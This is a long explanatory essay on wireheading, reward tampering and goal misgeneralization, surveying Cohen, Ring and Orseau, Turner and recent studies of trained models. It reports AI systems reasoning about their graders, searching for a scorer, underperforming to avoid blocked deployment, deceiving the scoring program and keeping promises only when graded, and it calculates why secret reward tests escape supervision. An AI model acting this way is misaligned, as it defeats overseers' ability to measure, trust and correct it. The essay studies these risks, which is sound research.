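Researchers often call interference of this kind wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from other reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. A better choice of reward can fix that problem, but preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal. Cohen similarly dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that the designers could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward more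 carefully, when the magic box already gives exactly the right number.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose useful work keeps the number on the box at 0.5, but the agent could instead hold up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. If the agent knew the proximal model was right, it could gain an extra 0.5 at every step. Suppose also that it has 1,000 steps left and would lose 0.3 in missed work by running the test.

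If the proximal model is $k$ bits longer than the distal model and there are no other candidates, a simplicity prior gives it a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+2^k}.$$

The test reveals which model is right, so its expected gain before costs is

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000 \times p = \frac{500}{1+2^k}.$$

When $k$ is 10, $p$ is 1/1,025 and the expected gain is about 0.49. This is more than 0.3, so the agent runs the test even though it is 99.9 per cent sure that it will learn nothing useful. When $k$ is 20, the expected gain is only about 0.0005, and the agent doesn't run the test. The agent breaks even when $2^k$ equals $500/0.3 - 1$, or about 1,666, so $k$ is about 10.7 bits.

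With the invented gap of 3 bits for the agent with a camera, the expected gain is about 56, nearly 200 times the loss from testing. If four proximal models of equal length all predict the number on the paper, their probabilities add up, which raises the threshold by 2 bits to 12.7.

The threshold falls if the agent has less time to use what it learns:

| Steps left | Largest gap at which the agent tests |
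|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 bits |
| 10 | 4.0 bits |
| 100 | 7.4 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.7 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20.7 bits |

Once the horizon is fairly long, doubling it adds about one bit to the threshold, and so does halving the reward the agent gives up to run the test. An agent that discounts each reward by 10 per cent per step of delay behaves much like one with 10 steps left, because its future rewards have the same total weight.

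On Hear This Idea, Cohen gave an extreme example of a test that isn't worth running. The agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other, and it cares only about its next five rewards. Since no reward exceeds 1, the test could raise its expected total reward by at most five billionths. Odds of a billion to one correspond to a gap of about 30 bits. With the other figures in our example unchanged, an agent facing that gap would run the test only if it had at least 640 million steps left, or about 20 years at one step per second.

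Designers could therefore discourage the test by giving the agent a short horizon, if they can enforce that horizon. Cohen warns that if a clock sets when the agent's time is up, we should ask how long the agent would need to break the clock.

An agent can also lose much more by running a test than the work it interrupts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody notices the paper and switches the agent off for good. The agent now risks losing the 500 it would have earned by working. That is an expected loss of 5, which lowers the threshold from 10.7 bits to about 6.5. A longer horizon increases the possible loss as fast as the possible gain, so the threshold stays below about 6.6 bits however far ahead the agent looks. Supervision can therefore deter a far-sighted agent from running a test that people would notice, but it would have little effect on a test the agent could run in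 secret.

These calculations assume that one test is decisive and that the agent would otherwise keep working. A less decisive test would be worth less. The argument requires only that the agent has a modest preference for the distal model, has some patience and can run one experiment without giving up much reward. These are undemanding conditions for an agent that plans to maximise its reward, but it is much less certain that advanced systems will be such agents.

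### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider what happens once an agent has found a way to control its own inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent can give the box a program, which the box applies to the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

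An idealised agent that maximises reward would program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it can expect without using the box, if there is one. Trying to use the box brings an average of at least $P$. Not using it brings at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since no reward can exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if

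$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.55, this happens once $P$ exceeds about 0.69. The agent may start sooner, because the calculation generously assumes perfect rewards in worlds without a box. If honest work earns a reward of 0.55 in every world, $P$ above 0.55 is enough.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that $P$ is as high as it needs to be. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument gives a reason why an agent might get that far. With 1,000 steps left and a test that loses it 0.3 in reward, the agent in our example runs the test even if the proximal model has a probability of 0.0006. So an agent may investigate an idea it thinks is almost certainly false, long before it would stake its future rewards on it.

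Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that don't maximise reward.

- One wants to reach a goal, but judges its success by its observations. It programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- One wants to predict its observations correctly, so it makes the box produce something predictable.
- One is a knowledge-seeking agent, which won't use the box all the time, because observations that it has written itself tell it nothing about the world outside.

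By the same reasoning, this last agent should be willing to hold up the paper to distinguish two models, but it would have no reason to leave the paper there. Wanting something other than reward isn't enough to avoid the problem, because the first two agents still judge their success by inputs they can fake.

Of the three agents that use the box, only the one that maximises reward still knows what is going on around it, because it needs to change only its reward and can let its other observations through. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still think clearly. The other two agents, which want a goal or correct predictions, have to replace what they see of the world.

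In a second set of thought experiments, the environment can also alter the agent's program. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged, in an environment that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After this happens enough times, the agent never tries the action again, even if it later becomes harmless. An agent might avoid the paper test for the same reason if it had learned to associate such tests with being switched off.

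### Turner's objection

The agents discussed so far all choose actions by working out what would bring them the most reward, or the most of whatever else they want. But engineers usually make a reinforcement learning agent by training a neural network. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training a network with reward will probably not make reward its main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without getting reward.

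Turner thinks of reward as a signal that changes the network and strengthens whatever processes led to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts some rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is dealing with rubbish and bins, so the training makes it better at noticing rubbish and more inclined to pick it up. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these changes. Training has never strengthened any process aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to want to press it. The robot might even have a reason not to press it, because if it trained itself to care about the button, it would stop clearing up the rubbish, which is what it cares about now.

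Turner argues that when training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects for wanting anything that always accompanies reward as much as for wanting reward itself. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a target, and the target is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. The robot's history is consistent with several possible goals, just as the camera agent's history is consistent with several world-models.

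Turner also denies that the standard convergence theorems apply. They guarantee that some learning methods will find the best policy for a given reward. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, an agent trained with such a method would eventually travel there to take it. But an agent that tried everything at least once would soon kill itself, so he expects practical agents not to explore this thoroughly. If they never try wireheading, training can't strengthen it.

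Suppose an untrained network has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering with its reward at each step, and training lasts a million steps. The chance that it ever tampers during training is then roughly one in a thousand. A planner like AIXI isn't protected by these low odds, because it can work out that tampering would increase its reward without ever having done it.

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods adjust the agent's policy directly from the rewards that follow its actions, without using a world-model to plan. The essay itself says that its main lessons probably apply more widely, but that the training method could substantially change what an agent comes to value. Turner also accepts that AIXI maximises reward and would take control of its own reward signal, but he doesn't think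 AIXI is a good guide to the systems that training produces.

He and Cohen therefore agree about agents that explicitly plan to maximise reward, but disagree about whether advanced trained systems will plan that way. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

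### Cohen's answer

When an interviewer from Hear This Idea put Turner's objection to him, Cohen suggested doing without the word "reward". An agent that plays a series of new video games has to learn what each one requires as it plays, so it needs some observation, such as the score, that it treats as information about what it should be doing. Whatever we call that observation, some physical process has to deliver it, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process. Similarly, an assistant might learn what its user wants from comments like "perfect, that's great". It could then hypothesize that what matters is the sound reaching its microphone.

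Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. His account allows for chess programs, which seem to do this, because they have an overwhelming preference for the distal model. He says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. He prefers the first description because it draws attention to the enormous inductive bias such an agent must have, and designers can then ask whether their own system has it.

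This reply seems good for agents that have to work out new tasks after training, but weaker for agents that learn one job and repeat it. A robot that only clears up rubbish may never need to find out what its reward depends on.

Turner's other main example is evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making this their goal. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and rather stupid optimiser that can learn only from things that have actually happened. Sperm banks, for instance, haven't existed long enough for evolution to make men want to donate to them. An algorithm with a good world-model can train a policy on imagined situations it has not yet encountered, including ones in which the usual signs of success no longer predict reward. It could therefore correct a policy that was about to pursue those signs instead of reward.

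But this reply depends on the algorithm having a world-model, and the methods named in Turner's note don't use one, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Turner also qualifies his position in the essay. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, thinks that training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, and says he hasn't analysed what happens if the network starts out as a language model. Many of the most capable systems are now made by training a language model with reinforcement learning.

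### Trained systems that reason about their scoring

Small agents will learn to tamper with their reward if tampering is an available action. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with a capped reward on DoorKey, a simple grid world in which the agent needs a key to get through a door. Without a tamper action, the agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but with one they solved it in only 2. On a harder task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it, though the researchers had expected 6 successes with it.

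These agents probably didn't need a theory about the source of their reward. In a small grid world with few actions, an agent is likely to come across the tamper action by chance, and training can then strengthen it. Turner foresaw this and advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing the button would do to it. The result supports that advice more than it supports Cohen's argument, which is about agents that look for the button deliberately.

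Large language models provide more relevant evidence because their written reasoning sometimes includes predictions about how their output will be scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model fixing a program might reason about whether hidden tests will check its work.

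Metagaming increased during this training, in tests of both alignment and difficult engineering. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it thought its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on such tasks. It considered a widening range of hypotheses about what was being rewarded, and it sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. This fits Cohen's first assumption quite well, and the search for a grader is a small step towards testing where the reward comes from. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also increased in a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

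In one task, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. As training went on, it reasoned about being evaluated much more often in this task, but not in another version where a low score would prevent deployment. So the model seems to have reasoned about its evaluation mainly when it had something to gain by underperforming.

A model can think about its grader without tampering with it. The rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, it increasingly reasoned about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started.

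Later alignment training reduced metagaming much more in one task than in another. In an impossible programming task, it fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of cases. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The larger drop could mean that the model had learned to be honest for better reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) found explicit reasoning about reward in a model that had not yet had alignment training. It concludes that such models could discover strategies for gaming their training more easily than its author had expected.

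These findings don't necessarily contradict Turner's account of how training works. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards. If it sometimes thinks about the grader and then does well, reinforcement learning will strengthen those thoughts along with its other thoughts, whereas Turner's robot had no thoughts about a grader to strengthen. But the findings do make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a trained system will care about how it is scored.

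Some systems have gone beyond thinking about where their reward comes from. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents made a sustained effort to deceive the program that scored them.

A model that follows its developers' wishes and a model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards will behave the same way as long as they believe the grader rewards what the developers want. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acts as it does, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used a causal intervention to tell the two kinds of model apart: they changed what the model believed.

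The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and other documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards one style of programming and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. If the first copy then used the first style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second copy used it in 40 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 30 percentage points towards the style the grader rewards. Greater familiarity with one style wouldn't explain this gap, because both copies had read about both styles.

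The gap tended to grow during o3's reinforcement learning, again in versions from before any safety training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively small. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The change was much smaller in a second such model, in which the habit seemed weaker.

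The experiment measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The model also didn't have to discover what the grader rewards, because it had already learned this from the documents, so the experiment starts at the point in Cohen's argument where the agent has already tested where its reward comes from.

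The same method worked for honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its work without the tool. Late in o3's training, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more than they had earlier. A model like this might keep its promises throughout testing because it thinks somebody is grading its honesty, and break them once it decides that nobody is.

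## Do trained networks favour the simple model, and is it the right one

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples. Large networks often have far more weights than examples, so a vast number of settings fit, and they can give very different answers to new questions. Nobody computes Solomonoff's prior during training, but training still ends with one of these settings, so it must favour some models over others, whether or not anybody intended this.

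There is good evidence that small networks favour simple models, but in several experiments the favoured model wasn't the one the designers wanted.

### Networks with random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, chose a problem small enough for them to measure this preference. Their networks compute Boolean functions with seven inputs and one output, each of which is 0 or 1. The inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible combinations, so 128 output bits, one for each combination, fully describe a function. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

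They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that produce a function is the network's prior probability for it, before any training. If all functions had been equally probable, practically none would have come up twice. In fact, a few simple functions came up again and again. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so Mingard and colleagues estimated it with a measure related to file compression, which gives low values to strings with repeated patterns. Writing $\tilde K(f)$ for this estimate, they found that the probability of a function $f$ was at most about

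$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This is close to the form of Solomonoff's prior, although nobody designed the network to have it.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference helps networks predict by weakening it. In one common type of network, they could do this by drawing the random initial weights from a wider range. They compared networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8. They trained each kind from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

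About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly. Each gives the training data a probability of 1, so only the prior can favour one over another. A learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. When the true function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias predicted well and those with the weaker bias did significantly worse. When the true function was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly.

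Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average one, but this wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. This nearly happened with the stronger bias. But if the probability of each function fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits, functions of 120 bits would together be about a thousand times as probable as functions of 20 bits.

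These priors describe untrained networks, and training might introduce further biases. Mingard and colleagues therefore multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the training data. The result closely matched the functions that trained networks reached. In these experiments, training worked roughly like drawing random weights repeatedly until a set fitted the examples.

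The bias could also be too strong. The function that the more strongly biased networks reached most often was typically simpler than the true one, while networks with the weaker bias usually reached functions that were too complicated.

Tests on two standard sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs, showed a similar pattern, though these problems were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that the training method introduces. Their result is therefore strong evidence about small networks and simple classification tasks, but only suggestive about a large agent that has to model cameras and people.

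### Small weights and short programs

Engineers often add a preference of their own by shrinking all the weights slightly after each step of training, a technique called weight decay. It favours networks with a small weight norm, which is a measure of the total size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for a certain kind of network, the smallest norm that can compute a function $f$ depends on the length of the shortest program for $f$:

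$$\min_{\theta}\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\delta$ is the smallest non-zero size a weight can have. When $p$ is 1, the left side is the total size of the weights in units of $\delta$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows without limit.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program that lists the non-zero weights and their positions. With $N$ non-zero weights, each position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits to state, so a network with few non-zero weights has a short description. The other half stores a program in a network. The pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large grid can encode the program's bits, at about $\log_2 N$ bits for each non-zero weight. The rest of the network decodes the program from the grid and runs it.

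Musat's theorem requires a network that applies the same layers repeatedly and has memory that can grow, since otherwise it could not run every program. Each weight must also have a fixed precision. Under these assumptions, Musat shows that the best possible result of training with weight decay compresses the data about as well as the most probable single model under Solomonoff's prior. Weight decay is therefore similar to MDL, which also picks one model. But the strength of the decay has to suit the complexity of the task, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find that result.

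Musat also considered drawing the weights of ever larger networks of this kind at random. If each weight is drawn independently, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce any output. So this theorem does not easily lead to a prior like the one Mingard and colleagues measured in their much simpler networks.

The theorem is not much help either when two models are almost equally simple, because it gives the norm only approximately. In the invented example of the chess agent, the distal model took 5,010 bits and the proximal model 105,012. The formula gives norms of about 408 and 6,296 units, so weight decay should clearly favour the distal model. For the agent with a camera, the models took 200,010 and 200,013 bits. Both norms come to about 11,358 units and differ by only 0.16, less than the smallest non-zero weight. An error of even 1 per cent in the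 formula would be over 100 units.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that concluding that networks predict well because they follow Occam's razor gives the preference for simplicity unjustified authority.

An older theory of machine learning does give simplicity some authority. Suppose we want to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it will taste good, and we only consider rules that draw a straight line between good and bad mangoes. Straight lines are inflexible, so a bad one is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. If we find a line that fits the sample, it will therefore probably work on the next mango too. This argument needs no assumption that the truth is simple. (If no line is any good, we will notice because none of them fits the sample.)

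A small class of complicated rules has the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have short formulas and only one adjustable number, but as a class they are so flexible that the guarantee fails.

This theory doesn't explain the success of large networks. Sterkenburg and his co-authors describe an experiment from 2017 in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in a standard training set random labels. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly, so they must be able to learn a very wide range of functions. Yet with the correct labels, the same networks predicted well on new pictures. They still did so without weight decay and other common restraints, though slightly less well.

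Mingard and colleagues, among others, explain this success by a preference for simple functions within the flexible class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem they know of connects the simplicity of an individual function with good predictions, and that a function's simplicity depends on the language chosen to describe it. The preference amounts to a specific assumption about which functions are likely to be right, and calling it Occam's razor makes it look like an application of an accepted principle.

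Musat proves that a network which fits enough training examples with a small enough norm will probably make few errors on new ones. But this seems to be the older argument in another form. There are few networks with a small norm, so a bad one is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. The proof doesn't imply that a network with a small norm will fit the data.

The objection is compatible with what Mingard and colleagues measured. They agree that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the data have a suitable structure, and that it gives no advantage when averaged over all possible functions. This leaves open why real data so often suit it. The world might be simple in the relevant way, or people might collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns. The answer may also differ from one subject to another. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and others, who found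 that a common type of network has a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a less suitable one for tables of data.

Ebtekar and colleagues, who showed that a learner with no bias can't acquire one from data, are more sympathetic to simplicity. They suggest how evolution might have started with a useful bias. Among creatures born with fixed rules for responding to their surroundings, rules that simple circuits can compute would be more common, much as simple functions were among Mingard's random networks. Creatures that survived a few tests would then do well on later ones if the correct responses also followed a simple rule, which is the assumption Sterkenburg and colleagues want justified.

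The guarantees about mangoes and small norms also require the new examples to come from the same source as the old ones, so they don't cover situations that never came up in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen before. The player starts at the far left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward.

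Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On these levels, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour and reward. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

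Other goals could have explained this behaviour, such as reaching the tall wall that the coin always lay beside. In further tests, the agents' behaviour fit "go right" better than "reach the wall". Each agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The two had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to value a location.

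These agents learned by a method that doesn't use a world-model to plan, so "go right" describes what they did rather than a hypothesis they held. The result fits Turner's account, in which training strengthens whatever accompanies reward, better than an account in which the agent weighs hypotheses about where its reward comes from.

"Go right" looks simpler than "get the coin", since an agent can follow it without recognising a coin, although Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of either goal. They suggest that a substitute goal may be easier to learn because it uses features that the network picks up more readily, or because it provides feedback more often. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were more keys than chests, the agents often collected all the keys before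 opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

Sometimes it isn't obvious which goal is simpler. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. So it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape, perhaps because a single point of the image is enough to tell the colour. But if it had chosen the red line, we could no doubt have found a reason to call shape simpler.

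One response is to distrust simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions. If a very small network solves such a problem, it has probably found a shortcut that works only in the data at hand, so small networks can be used to detect shortcuts. This is sensible for recognising objects in photographs, but distrusting simplicity is also an assumption about the problem. In Mingard's experiments with simple targets, a preference for complicated functions would have made the predictions worse.

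### How varied levels break the tie

Changing the training levels is a more direct remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and more random levels helped further. That would be 2,000 levels out of 100,000. A single level could have been enough for an agent that considered only the two goals and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided it touched a coin halfway along and received the reward.

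The network needs more levels with moved coins partly because an agent that just goes right rarely misses the coin in training. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) estimates that an agent that ignores a moved coin still runs into it about 55 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of the training levels have moved coins, such an agent misses the coin in 45 per cent of them, which is less than 1 per cent of all levels. Training therefore gives only a weak signal to change the agent's behaviour.

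The same figure shows how a test score can overstate what an agent has learned. A standard agent in that study collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but the agent that ignored the coin still collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could arise because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere in training. Another group repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with the coin placed at random within the last 20 per cent of each level, and the trained agent could then find coins anywhere in the level. Mazes seem to be harder. In one of Langosco's experiments, a mouse trained to find cheese in the upper right of a maze kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

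*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a later method that searches for the useful levels automatically. An adversary chooses training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses the most reward when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary picks those levels more often. When only 1 per cent of the available levels had the cheese away from the corner, every version of the method taught the mouse to find the cheese, while mice trained on levels picked at random still learned the wrong goal. In a game with keys and chests, however, one version's adversary chose the informative levels no more often than chance.

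This method needs a source that contains some informative levels, and the correct reward in those levels. The 2023 paper tried to do without that reward. Its agent, ACE, continued to learn on levels where the coin had moved but received no information about reward there. It went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. ACE could have learned from the new levels that the coin and the end of the level were different things, but not which of them brought the reward, so something in the method's design must have favoured the coin.

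Varied training helps in CoinRun because the game actually rewards getting the coin. In the box and camera example, varied training would only favour the proximal model, as the sheet of paper does.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An agent that walks past the coin reveals its mistake, but a network that only makes predictions may not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the movements of planets and then tested whether it had learned the physics behind them.

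A network with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated records of planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws. The starting conditions were modelled on known planets outside our solar system, and each record gave the planets' positions at regular intervals of either a week or six months. In solar systems it had never seen, the network predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

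Predicting a planet's next position accurately doesn't require knowledge of forces. Suppose a planet moves in a circle around a sun at the origin and takes six time steps to go round. Its next position is always its current position minus its previous one. If it was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87), it will go to (−0.5, 0.87). This rule is exact for that planet, but it doesn't involve mass or gravity. Similarly, Kepler could predict orbits accurately from the shapes of ellipses before Newton explained why planets follow them.

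To see which kind of model their network had, Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks. According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They trained the network a little further to predict these forces in our own solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true values. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed very little help to fill in the rest. Its predictions were poor.

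They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

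The comparison may be somewhat unfair. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, so the network may not be able to infer the mass from the planet's positions. This could explain why the network got the overall size of a force wrong, but it is a weaker explanation for formulas that leave out distance. The search program will also return a formula even if the network's answers follow none, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network wasn't using Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws.

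In another test, which didn't depend on gravity, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the correct answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained the network on each dataset and compared its answers for other orbits. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

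These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mingard and colleagues, even though Newton's law is a simple rule. A law that a physicist can state briefly may not be the easiest for a network to use when it only has to predict the next position. Much of the law's value comes from applying it to many different problems, and the original training contained only one. Vafa and colleagues mention that other researchers recovered Newton's law from a network trained on orbits after changing the network's design.

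Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, recorded as lists of moves, and the networks' preferred next moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time or more. To test whether the networks kept track of the board, the researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two different games that reach the same position. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, one network trained on Othello scored 0.70, and a copy without that training scored 0.71. Other kinds of network did gain from the training, but none scored above 0.71.

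A network trained to draw the board often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. So the networks seem to group together positions that allow the same next moves. This grouping is coarser than a bisimulation, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later. The coarseness need not harm a network that can use the whole game so far for each prediction, but it matters more if the network has to predict which player has more pieces. Networks that scored better on tests with random labels also tended to learn new tasks of this kind better, a difference that their success at choosing legal moves could not have revealed.
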